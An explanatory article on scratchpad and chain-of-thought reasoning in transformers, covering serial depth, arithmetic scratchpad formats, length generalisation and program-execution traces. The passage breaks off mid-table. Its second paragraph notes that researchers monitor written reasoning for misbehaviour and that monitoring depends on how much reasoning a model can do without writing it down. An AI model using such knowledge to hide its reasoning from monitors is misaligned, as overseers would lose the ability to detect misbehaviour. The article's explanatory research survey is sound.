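# Scratchpad reasoning in transformers: how written intermediate steps extend what a model can compute

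## How a transformer answers, and what a scratchpad changes

A scratchpad is intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer and can read back as it continues. For instance, a model adding two long numbers may write out each column's digit and carry before it writes the sum. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of processing stages, called layers, before producing output, so a hard question gets as many layers as an easy one. With a scratchpad, the model can go through its layers again for every piece of text it writes. It can also keep partial results in the text instead of holding everything in its internal activity.

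Scratchpad reasoning was first used for arithmetic and small computer programs, and capable models now usually use it for difficult work. Developers and safety researchers also read the written steps, or have another model read them, to check for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this monitoring can work partly because a transformer cannot carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing down intermediate steps. Their argument depends on how many steps a model can take before it has to write something down.

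### From text to the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. Nye and colleagues put spaces between the digits in their addition problems so that each digit would be a separate token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it is in the text.

The vectors then pass through the layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a layer as having two parts. Attention mixes information between positions by giving each position a weighted sum of the vectors at other positions, with more weight on those most relevant to it. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the text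 determines a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

Within a layer, the model can process all positions at the same time, because no position needs another's result from that layer. Transformers owe much of their success to this parallelism. During training the full text is already available, so the network can learn to predict the second, third and thousandth tokens simultaneously, and developers can spread the work over many processors. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* points out that this advantage largely disappears after training, when the model has to produce text one token at a time with an architecture optimised for parallel processing.

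Generation is a loop. The model appends its new token to the text, and the longer text goes in again at the first layer. If F(w) stands for the token that the model produces from a text w, then the text after i rounds is

w<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i−1</sub> · F(w<sub>i−1</sub>),

where the dot means "followed by" and w<sub>0</sub> is the prompt. The name for this is autoregressive generation. In practice the software stores what it has already computed for earlier positions, so only the newest token has to travel through the layers, but the result is the same as if the model had read everything afresh.

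### Counting the steps

Attention at any layer uses what the layer below has computed, so results can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not back down to lower layers. If a 50-layer model computes a partial result at layer 40, later positions can use it only in the ten layers from 41 to 50. To make the result available at layer 1, the model has to write it out as a token.

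That gives a simple way to measure how much step-by-step work is possible. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the one before. Take one layer as one operation and let L be the number of layers. In a one-pass answer, with no intermediate tokens before it, the chain runs through the layers once and has length L. If the model first writes one scratchpad token, the chain can run up through L layers to that token, enter again at the bottom and run through another L. After T scratchpad tokens there have been T passes, and one more produces the answer:

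serial depth ≈ (T + 1) × L.

With 50 layers and 200 scratchpad tokens, the chain can be 201 × 50 = 10,050 layers long, compared with 50 for the direct answer. A longer prompt adds width by giving each layer more positions to process in parallel, but the chain stays 50 layers long. The contrast is sharpest when the total work is equal, as in the last two rows of the table. A "layer run" there means one layer applied at one position.

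| Set-up (50 layers) | Layer runs | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt, direct answer | 5,000 | 50 |
| 300-token prompt, direct answer | 15,000 | 50 |
| 100-token prompt, then 200 scratchpad tokens | 15,000 | 10,050 |

Counting layers is a little crude. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask what a layer even is: whether a normalisation step counts as one, for example, or whether attention ought to count for more than a simpler layer. They prefer to break the network down into elementary operations on one or two numbers and to measure the longest path through those. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar method and arrive at a rough formula for one pass of a standard transformer:

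depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer. A computer can add S numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in about log₂ S rounds.

A longer prompt does add a little depth. For 50 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 50 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 4,000 operations. Doubling the text raises this to 4,050, while writing a single scratchpad token and reading it back adds roughly another 4,000. The totals depend on how operations are counted. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more to happen in one operation, get 1,954. The counting rules hardly change the comparison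 between a longer prompt and a written token, and the number of layers is a good enough unit for most purposes.

That number has not grown much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the larger open models of 2026, has 61 layers. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has risen with roughly the fourth root of their active parameters, the adjustable numbers that take part in a given pass, so that a model sixteen times as large would be about twice as deep. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, GPT-6 Astra included, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have obtained longer computations mainly by letting models write more. (A looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times per token, needs a correction: L then has to include the repetitions.)

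### What the count leaves out

The figure of 10,050 is a maximum, reached only if each written token depends on the ones before it and the model uses that dependence. If a user had typed 200 dots after the question, the serial depth would still be 50, because a dot fixed in advance carries no result from one pass to the next. Theorists therefore treat such padding as width. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within the same limited class of problems even with a lot of padding or much longer vectors. If the number of layers grows even slowly with input length, the model can solve problems that probably lie outside that class.

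A 50-layer model with 200 scratchpad tokens is weaker than a network with 10,050 real layers. Each real layer passes on a full vector for every position in the text, while a written token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so each token carries at most 18 bits. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a sufficiently deep sequential model can always imitate a transformer that writes N tokens, with depth scaled up by N. A transformer imitating a deep sequential model can need many written tokens. On a task that strings k lookups together, for example, a one-layer transformer has to write at least k tokens unless it is very wide.

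A task may also need less depth than it appears to. For the instruction "start with 7; three times over, multiply by 3 and subtract 4", the obvious scratchpad contains 17, 47 and 137. But each round triples the distance from 2, so the answer can be computed directly as 2 + 5 × 27 = 137. A procedure that people carry out in sequence may well have a shallow equivalent like this, and a model with few layers could find it. Other tasks seem to have none. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including repeated squaring and the composition of many permutations. Letting the model write its steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in models with few layers, where a lack of serial depth should matter most.

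### From program execution to reasoning models

Before transformers existed, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network to read a short Python program one character at a time and then print its output without writing any intermediate steps. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each character to the next, so its chain of operations grows with the length of the input. The transformer design drops that property to allow parallel training. The recurrent network still read each program only once and had limited memory, so Zaremba and Sutskever used only programs that could be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass.

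Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, addressed the fixed amount of computation by adding a unit that determines, after each internal step, whether the network takes another or answers. Training penalised every extra step, so the network had to balance accuracy against time. One test was parity, or determining whether a list of 64 entries contains an odd or even number of ones. Without the extra steps, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With them, and a low enough penalty, the average error fell below 5%. One weakness was that the experimenter had to choose the penalty by hand, and the network's behaviour was quite sensitive to the choice.

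By 2021 large transformers could write working programs, yet GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. Nye and colleagues attributed this partly to requiring the model to answer in one forward pass. They cited Graves's approach but left the network unchanged and instead changed the task so that the desired output included the intermediate steps. For programs, the scratchpad held a trace that listed each line executed, in order, and the values of the variables after it.

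They taught models to do this in two ways, both of which appear throughout later research. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. For addition, they used 100,000 examples with the working written out. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. For evaluating polynomials, four examples were enough to show the format. Accuracy rose on addition, polynomials and, with enough training data, real programs.

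The following year Jason Wei and colleagues at Google popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples contain solutions in ordinary language instead of a fixed notation. In this sense, a chain of thought is a scratchpad written mostly in prose. Theoretical work tends to ignore the difference. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, for example, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use both terms for any tokens a model generates and reads before it answers.

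A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts, without being asked to. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in early 2025. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and mostly leaves the wording of the steps to the model. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had suggested a similar approach as a next step, in which the model would be rewarded for correct answers but receive less reward the more scratchpad tokens it used.

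### What a model could compute and what it learns

Research on scratchpads addresses two questions that are easy to confuse. Expressivity is what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not anyone knows how to find that setting. Learnability is what training can find with a feasible amount of data and computation. The serial-depth count concerns expressivity because it limits what a 50-layer model could do in one pass with any weights.

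An impossibility result about expressivity also limits training, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. But it rules out only a transformer that solves a problem perfectly for inputs of every length. A real model may still do well on special cases or, as Nye and colleagues note, in effect memorise the answers for all inputs up to some size. A possibility result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never come close to them.

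Zaremba and Sutskever's addition experiment shows how far what a network learns can fall short of what it can express. They trained the same kind of network on the same task and varied only how the difficulty of the examples changed during training, so what the network could express was the same in every run. The obvious curriculum, gradually lengthening the numbers, worked far less well than combining that schedule with a constant supply of examples of mixed difficulty, which produced 99% accuracy on nine-digit sums. That score is somewhat inflated, because the network received the correct earlier digits whenever it predicted the next one.

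A scratchpad lets the model carry out a longer chain of operations before it answers. Training examples that spell out the working also directly train the model to use those extra operations.

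## Teaching long addition by writing out the carries

Long addition was a natural first test for scratchpads because people already do it step by step on paper. Each step adds two digits and a carry, and longer numbers only require more steps.

### The working for 29 + 57

The scratchpad that Nye and colleagues used for 29 + 57 has four lines. Tags mark its start and end, and the answer follows the closing tag.

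| Text | What it stores | What the model reads to write it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The whole problem and a carry of 0 | The question |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | The digits still to add, the result so far (6) and a carry of 1 | 9, 7 and the carry of 0 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | No digits left to add, the result 86 and a carry of 0 | 2, 5, the carry of 1, and the 6 to copy |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, placed in front of the result | The carry of 0 and the result 86 |
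| 8 6 (the answer) | The sum without the leading zero | The line above |

"C" stands for the carry, and the comma separates the digits still to add from the result so far. Each line takes several forward passes. In the second line, one pass produces the 6 in 9 + 7 = 16, and a later pass produces the carry of 1 from the same two digits. Most of the other passes only copy existing text. No pass would have to handle more than one column, even for 50-digit numbers.

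Each line repeats everything the next one needs, so the model never has to look further back than the line above. The repetition is expensive, though. With two n-digit numbers, the line after k columns holds 2(n − k) digits still to add and k digits of result. Leaving out the carries and the final line, the scratchpad therefore contains

Σ<sub>k=0..n</sub> [2(n − k) + k] = 3n(n + 1)/2

digits. That is 9 digits for 29 + 57, 165 for a pair of ten-digit numbers and about 1.5 million for a pair of thousand-digit numbers.

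### Why writing the carries might help

Nye and colleagues gave four reasons to expect an improvement. Two follow from how any scratchpad works. The model makes more passes on an eight-digit problem than on a two-digit one, which they call adaptive computation time, and the text stores the digits and the carry.

The third reason has to do with small errors. Inside the network, a carry is a pattern of continuous values that can be slightly off, and in a long internal computation the deviations can grow. Nye and colleagues mention Neural Turing Machines, an earlier design with a continuous memory, as a method in which this can happen. To write a carry down, the model has to settle on 0 or 1. A pattern that only leans towards 1 then becomes the same token as one that points there firmly, and the next column starts from an exact value. (If the model settles on the wrong token, the next column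 starts from a wrong value, and a later section deals with how such errors build up.)

Finally, people can read the scratchpad, find the column where the model went wrong and revise the format. Nye and colleagues found this useful in their work. Of the four reasons, only this one requires the text to make sense to a person, since the others would also apply to a code that only the model could read.

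### What the training achieved

The addition experiment used models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on web pages and dialogue. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned each on sums of numbers with one to eight digits, with the working written out. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 32 examples each, so a model went through the 100,000 training examples less than twice. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on sums without any working. They tested every model on 10,000 problems of up to eight digits, and on 1,000 nine-digit and 1,000 ten-digit problems, which were longer than any in training.

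Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad solved addition problems of up to eight digits, while those without one failed even at 1 billion parameters. On nine- and ten-digit problems, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size. Nye and colleagues published these results as curves, without percentages. Two extra digits is a modest extension, but it suggests that the larger models had learned something about columns that also applied to longer numbers.

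The written steps seem to help because the model can use them when it answers. Worked examples also contain much more to learn from than bare sums, so scratchpad training might have taught the models to add better without writing anything. To check, Nye and colleagues took models trained with the scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. The earlier scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, so richer training examples cannot be the whole explanation for the gain.

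The check does not show that one pass is too short for addition, which in theory a fixed number of layers can handle. Nor does it show that no other kind of training could teach a model to do without the written steps. Later work on multiplication makes this distinction clear. As *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out, digit k of a product, counting from 0 on the right, is

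p<sub>k</sub> = (Σ<sub>i+j=k</sub> a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> + r<sub>k−1</sub>) mod 10,

where a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are digits of the two numbers and r<sub>k−1</sub> is the carry from the column to the right. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on four small products and on a carry that reflects six others.

Ordinary training does not teach a model to do four-digit multiplication without writing out the steps. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with 2 to 12 layers all scored below 1% on it. The same project raised a 2-layer model to 99% by adding one element to the training method, still without training on written steps. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, this model had developed attention patterns that store partial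 products and retrieve them later. Suitable weights therefore exist for a network of that size, but ordinary training did not find them.

### When a single step is too large

Nye and colleagues next tried polynomials. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model writes the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) in the scratchpad and then gives the total, 5. The polynomials had degree three at most, whole-number coefficients and inputs from −10 to 10, and results between −1,000 and 1,000.

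| | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 137-billion-parameter model, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |

The scratchpad helped in both settings, but even the better model got almost half the answers wrong. The steps are larger than any in the addition format, which may be part of the reason. To write the value of 4x³ at x = 6, the model has to cube 6 and multiply by 4 without writing anything in between, and finding the total can require adding four terms at once.

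*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a 6-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters that could add two numbers almost perfectly but scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. Given 983 × 43, the model computed all six partial products correctly, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 down to 3 × 3 = 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its format required it to add all the partial products without writing running totals. The paper attributes the failure to the network's depth, though training could also be a cause. Either way, a format with running totals would have required only additions of two numbers, which the model could already do.

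### Lowest digit first

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of writing the same sums. The plain format gives the answer in the usual order, so 128 + 367 is followed by 495. The reversed format gives 594, with the units first. A simplified scratchpad records the digit and carry for each column, and a detailed one writes out every intermediate step. They trained a 6-layer model from scratch on three-digit addition and fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 examples in each format.

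| Format | Examples the small model needed for 100% | GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | GPT-3 Curie | GPT-3 Ada (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Never reached it | 34% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Reversed | Over 4,000 | 80.9% | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 88.7% | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

For the two smaller GPT-3 models, a brief scratchpad was no better than reversing the answer, and only the detailed one made them reliable. But the detailed format uses many more tokens per example, and Lee and colleagues found that the reversed format needed the fewest total training tokens to teach the small model addition.

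It may seem odd that reversing the answer helps at all, since it adds no tokens. The reason is what the model has to know when it writes each digit. 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,444 + 5,556 is 10,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the sum, so a model that starts on the left has to take every column into account before it writes anything. A model that starts on the right can follow the school rule:

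s<sub>i</sub> = (a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i−1</sub>) mod 10,

r<sub>i</sub> = 1 if a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i−1</sub> ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the digit to write in column i and r<sub>i</sub> is the carry out of that column. Each step depends only on two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn.

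The reversed format does not record the carry, but the model can work it out from the previous column. If the two digits there add up to 10 or more, there was a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there was none. If they add up to exactly 9, there was a carry if the answer digit written for that column is 0, and none if it is 9. The answer digits already written therefore serve as a small scratchpad.

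The advantage grew with the length of the numbers. As Lee and colleagues went up to ten digits, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the other three needed about as many as before. The reversed format still gave 100% accuracy when they left 500 of the three-digit numbers out of training, so the models had not simply memorised sums. But when they left out one length from the middle of the range, the model did poorly on numbers of that length, and they never saw a model succeed on numbers longer than those in training.

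### Longer numbers than in training

Length generalisation is success on problems longer than any in training. A column rule that works for ten digits should work for thirty, but the model also has to find the right digits to apply it to. A token's position in the text is a poor guide, because the units digit is third from the left in a three-digit number and thirtieth in a thirty-digit one. A model trained only on short numbers has also had no training on the later positions.

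Position coupling, which two groups introduced independently in 2024 (one under the name Abacus), gives all the units digits in a problem the same position number, all the tens digits the next one, and so on. The numbering starts at a random point in each training example so that the model trains on large position numbers as well as small ones. This was enough for adding two long numbers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) combined position coupling with a scratchpad of running totals to handle many numbers at once.

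For 57 + 48 + 96, the running totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. The model writes them in reverse, padded with zeros to equal length, and every digit has two labels.

| | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the text | question | question | question | scratchpad | scratchpad | scratchpad | scratchpad |
| Place labels | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 |
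| Number label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To produce the last total, the model adds 096 and 501, which share the number label 3. For the first digit, it looks up the 6 and the 5, which share the place label 2, adds them to get 11, and writes the 1. Each new digit depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens, however many numbers the question contains.

Cho and colleagues trained models to add up to ten numbers of up to ten digits and tested them on up to thirty numbers of up to thirty digits. Their standard 6-layer model had a median accuracy of at least 67.8% at every combination of number length and count, and a 2-layer version reached at least 90%. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy corresponds to roughly one wrong token in 10,000.

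Neither technique was enough alone. Accuracy outside the trained range was close to zero without the scratchpad, even with position coupling. Models that used the scratchpad with other ways of representing position failed completely at adding thirteen numbers of thirteen digits. The attention patterns fit this account. When adding eleven numbers without a scratchpad, a model attended to eleven positions for every digit it wrote.

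Multiplication required a scratchpad in two stages. For 37 × 925, the model first writes 37 × 5, 37 × 2 and 37 × 9, then adds them with the proper shifts, again keeping a running total. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, the model could multiply 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of about 79%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) takes the idea of local steps further by laying out long multiplication so that each step involves only neighbouring cells. With this layout, a model with 321 parameters works on numbers 683 times as long as those in training. The paper argues that the long-range dependencies that make multiplication look hard come from the usual layout, not from multiplication itself.

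In all these cases, someone who already knew the algorithm designed the layout. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for tasks with a well-defined structure and that their design choices rely heavily on intuition. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) concludes from a survey of the field that reversed digits and special position labels often cannot be applied to models that have already been trained, although the GPT-3 results above show that fine-tuning on reversed sums can sometimes work.

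### Long arithmetic in current models

General-purpose models add without a layout designed for the task. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, though it still sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied its result. Some of the models, such as GPT-5, can reason before they show an answer, so the scores don't purely measure one-pass addition.

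Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. In what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Together these accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The training formats address both problems, since position coupling lines up the columns and a scratchpad records the carries.

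How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects its accuracy. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, with any one or two left over at the end, and it was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Errors on close carries looked largely independent of one another, but *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that overall accuracy fell more steeply with length than it would if errors were independent.

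Current models' reliance on intermediate tokens is clearer in multiplication than in addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very well on its addition tasks with or without reasoning, but very poorly on multiplication and division without it. With reasoning, they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 most models could multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time without written reasoning, but even the leading ones still could not multiply five-digit numbers this way.

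With reasoning switched on, models can solve much longer problems. On 31 October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten models without tools on 220 problems, 20 at each length, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The table gives the number of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | 100-digit sums (of 20) | 300-digit sums (of 20) | 1,000-digit sums (of 20) | 20-digit products (of 20) | All problems (of 220) |
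|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 121 |

Each model had only one attempt per problem, so differences of a few points mean little. The models differed more in how they failed. Most of the open-weight models failed mainly by running out of tokens. The limit allows about 33 tokens per column of a thousand-digit sum, which is plenty for a compact record of digits and carries but far too few for the 1.5 million digits that the 2021 format would need. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit every time, and their few wrong answers looked just like their correct ones. Letting a model write out its steps is not always enough to improve its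 results. The smallest model in the test, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems without a chain of thought and only 3 with one, because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

Mohsenvand also retrained that smallest model to work on one column at a time. For addition, it receives only a carry and two digits, any of which may be blank, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. If the model is right on all 242, it must be right on sums of any length, and it did solve all 220 problems in the test. Testing cannot give this guarantee for an ordinary scratchpad, where each step can also read the steps before it. Mohsenvand proved that, for any finite set of tests, some possible model passes them all and still fails on a longer problem. The theorem does not imply that any particular model will fail, and inductive scratchpads, which restrict what each step may read, partly remedy the problem.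 The guarantee for the one-column model also depends on a conventional program, which has to lay out the problem, choose what the model receives next and put each digit in its place.

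## Predicting what a program does by tracing it

Someone had to design the written steps for addition and multiplication, but a computer program already specifies its steps, so the interpreter (the software that runs the code) can record them automatically. Nye and colleagues used this in a more general task, predicting the output of a given Python function on a given input. Language models at the time did this badly, even when they could write programs to solve the same problems.

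### The trace of a short loop

One of their example programs doubles a number twice. With clearer variable names, it reads:

```
def f(x):
    x += 0
    count = 2
    while count > 0:
        count -= 1
        x *= 2
    return x

output = f(6)
```

To answer directly, the model writes only the output, 24. The trace takes twelve steps:

| Step | Line executed | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|
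| 1 | def f(x): | (only the function itself) |
| 2 | output = f(6) | x = 6 |
| 3 | x += 0 | x = 6 |
| 4 | count = 2 | x = 6, count = 2 |
| 5 | while count > 0: | x = 6, count = 2 |
| 6 | count -= 1 | x = 6, count = 1 |
| 7 | x *= 2 | x = 12, count = 1 |
| 8 | while count > 0: | x = 12, count = 1 |
| 9 | count -= 1 | x = 12, count = 0 |
| 10 | x *= 2 | x = 24, count = 0 |
| 11 | while count > 0: | x = 24, count = 0 |
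| 12 | return x | output = 24 |

At each step the model has to work out which line runs next and what that line changes. After step 7 it has to return to the top of the loop, and after step 11 it has to leave the loop because the count has reached 0. The code and the latest state are enough to work out each step, much as two digits and a carry are enough to add one column of a sum.

The length of the trace depends on how long the program runs, not on how long its text is. If the count starts at n, there are 3n + 6 steps, so changing the 2 to 200 lengthens the trace from 12 steps to 606. The output is simply x × 2<sup>n</sup>, though, so a model that recognises the pattern can answer without tracing anything. (Programs in general have no such shortcut, as the next section explains.)

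### Automatically generated programs

Nye and colleagues first tested a model with about 137 billion parameters on simple programs made up of small integers, loops and if-statements. They used 400 programs for training and 200 for testing, with three inputs each, and counted a program as solved only if the model got all three outputs right.

| | Direct answer | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| Three solved examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
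| Fine-tuned on the training programs | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% depends on a change to the scoring rule. The original rule checked the value of "output" in the last line of the trace, but the model kept using the variable's name from inside the function. On one program that returns 20, it traced the calculation correctly but wrote 20 under the wrong name. The model would have scored roughly zero under the original rule, so Nye and colleagues checked the value under the function's variable name instead. That seems reasonable, since the model had found the right value, but they made the change after seeing the results. The fine-tuned scores are the safer comparison because they needed no such change.

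### Programs written by people

The main test used MBPP, a set of 1,000 short programming problems. Each comes with a correct, human-written Python program and three test inputs. The programs work with text, lists and dictionaries as well as numbers, and some use recursion or call libraries.

The model could write at most 512 tokens. Nye and colleagues reported results only for the 212 of 500 evaluation problems whose traces fit within that limit for all three inputs. The scores therefore leave out the programs with the longest traces, where a model has the most steps to get right.

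| Training data | Method | Programs with all three outputs right | Single outputs right | Whole traces right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP programs | Direct | 10.3% | 22.0% | – |
| 374 MBPP programs | Trace | 5.1% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| With 17,000 sampled programs | Direct | 5.1% | 12.3% | – |
| With 17,000 sampled programs | Trace | 17.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| Sampled programs and single lines | Trace | 23.4% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
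| Sampled programs and CodeNet | Trace | 25.2% | 45.3% | 42.1% |
| Sampled programs, single lines and CodeNet | Trace | 26.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

When trained on only the 374 programs, the tracing model got all three outputs right for 5.1% of programs, compared with 10.3% for the model that answered directly. When each output was counted separately, the tracing model was slightly ahead, at 24.6% to 22.0%. The ranking changes because the tracing model more often got only one or two of a program's outputs right. Programs with all three right account for 10.3 of the direct model's 22.0 points, but only 5.1 of the tracing model's 24.6.

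To get more data, Nye and colleagues had the original model write 80 attempts at each of the 374 training problems. They ran the attempts, discarded those that crashed, and recorded what the others did, which gave them 17,000 new programs. Many of these may have been wrong solutions, but they were still usable because the task is to predict what a program actually does.

Adding the sampled programs to the training data raised accuracy from 5.1% to 17.3% with tracing but lowered it from 10.3% to 5.1% with direct answers. A trace gives the correct result of every line, so each new program adds many small examples of how Python works, while a direct example adds only a final output. That may explain why the data helped tracing much more, but not why direct answers got worse.

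Training on two larger data sources raised the tracing score to 26.6%. One contained about 9 million examples of a single line of code, with the variables' values before and after it ran. The other contained 670,904 traces from CodeNet, a collection of people's submissions to coding problems, including some that crashed. Nye and colleagues report no results for a model trained on either source to predict outputs directly, so there is no comparable direct-prediction score for the best tracing result.

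### Right answers after wrong traces

The output is the last entry in the trace, so a fully correct trace always ends in the correct output. But a model can make a mistake in the trace and still get the output right. With little training data, 24.6% of outputs and only 6.7% of traces were correct, so about 73% of the correct outputs followed a trace with at least one mistake. With the most data, 46.0% of outputs and 41.9% of traces were correct, and the share of correct outputs that followed a faulty trace fell to about 9%.

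Some mistakes in a trace don't affect the result, such as a wrong value for a variable that the program never uses again. If a function returns only True or False, the model can also get the right answer by luck. Or the model may work out the output from the code, as a direct model does, and write it down whatever the trace contains. This could have happened often in the low-data experiment, where the direct model got 22.0% of outputs right without a trace.

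The gap may have narrowed at the end because the model had come to rely on its traces, but more accurate traces would have narrowed it anyway. To tell which, researchers would have to alter a trace and see whether the answer changes, and a later section covers such tests. The scores do show that a correct output is weak evidence of a correct trace, since almost three in four of the low-data model's correct outputs came with an incorrect trace.

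### Training on millions of traces

*CRUXEval* (2024) introduced a set of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long, that became a standard test of output prediction. GPT-4 scored 63% and the best open models scored 44%.

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, applied the 2021 method to much more data. They collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs for them automatically, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with room for 8,192 tokens. On CRUXEval, a version that answered directly got 49.3% of outputs right, while one that wrote traces in the 2021 format got 78.7%. The full trace was correct in 75.5% of cases, so only about 4% of the correct answers followed a faulty trace.

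They also compared two shorter formats. A compact trace lists only the variables that have changed. With a dynamic scratchpad, the model reads the code and the current state, writes the next state, and continues from there without keeping a history. The state then has to include information that the history would otherwise provide. In a loop over the letters a, b, a, for example, the current letter does not show whether the loop is at the first a or the last, so the state also needs a position.

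The dynamic scratchpad did somewhat worse than the other formats on CRUXEval's short functions, at 73.3%, but much better on long runs. For a program that simulates a binary counter, the full trace led to the right output for four of nine inputs, the compact trace for five and the dynamic scratchpad for eight. One of those eight required 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) then trained Code World Model, a larger open model with 32 billion parameters, partly on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The team also trained smaller versions with and without the traces, and the traces raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The full model can answer CRUXEval questions in several ways.

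| How Code World Model answers | CRUXEval outputs right | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 66.6% | – |
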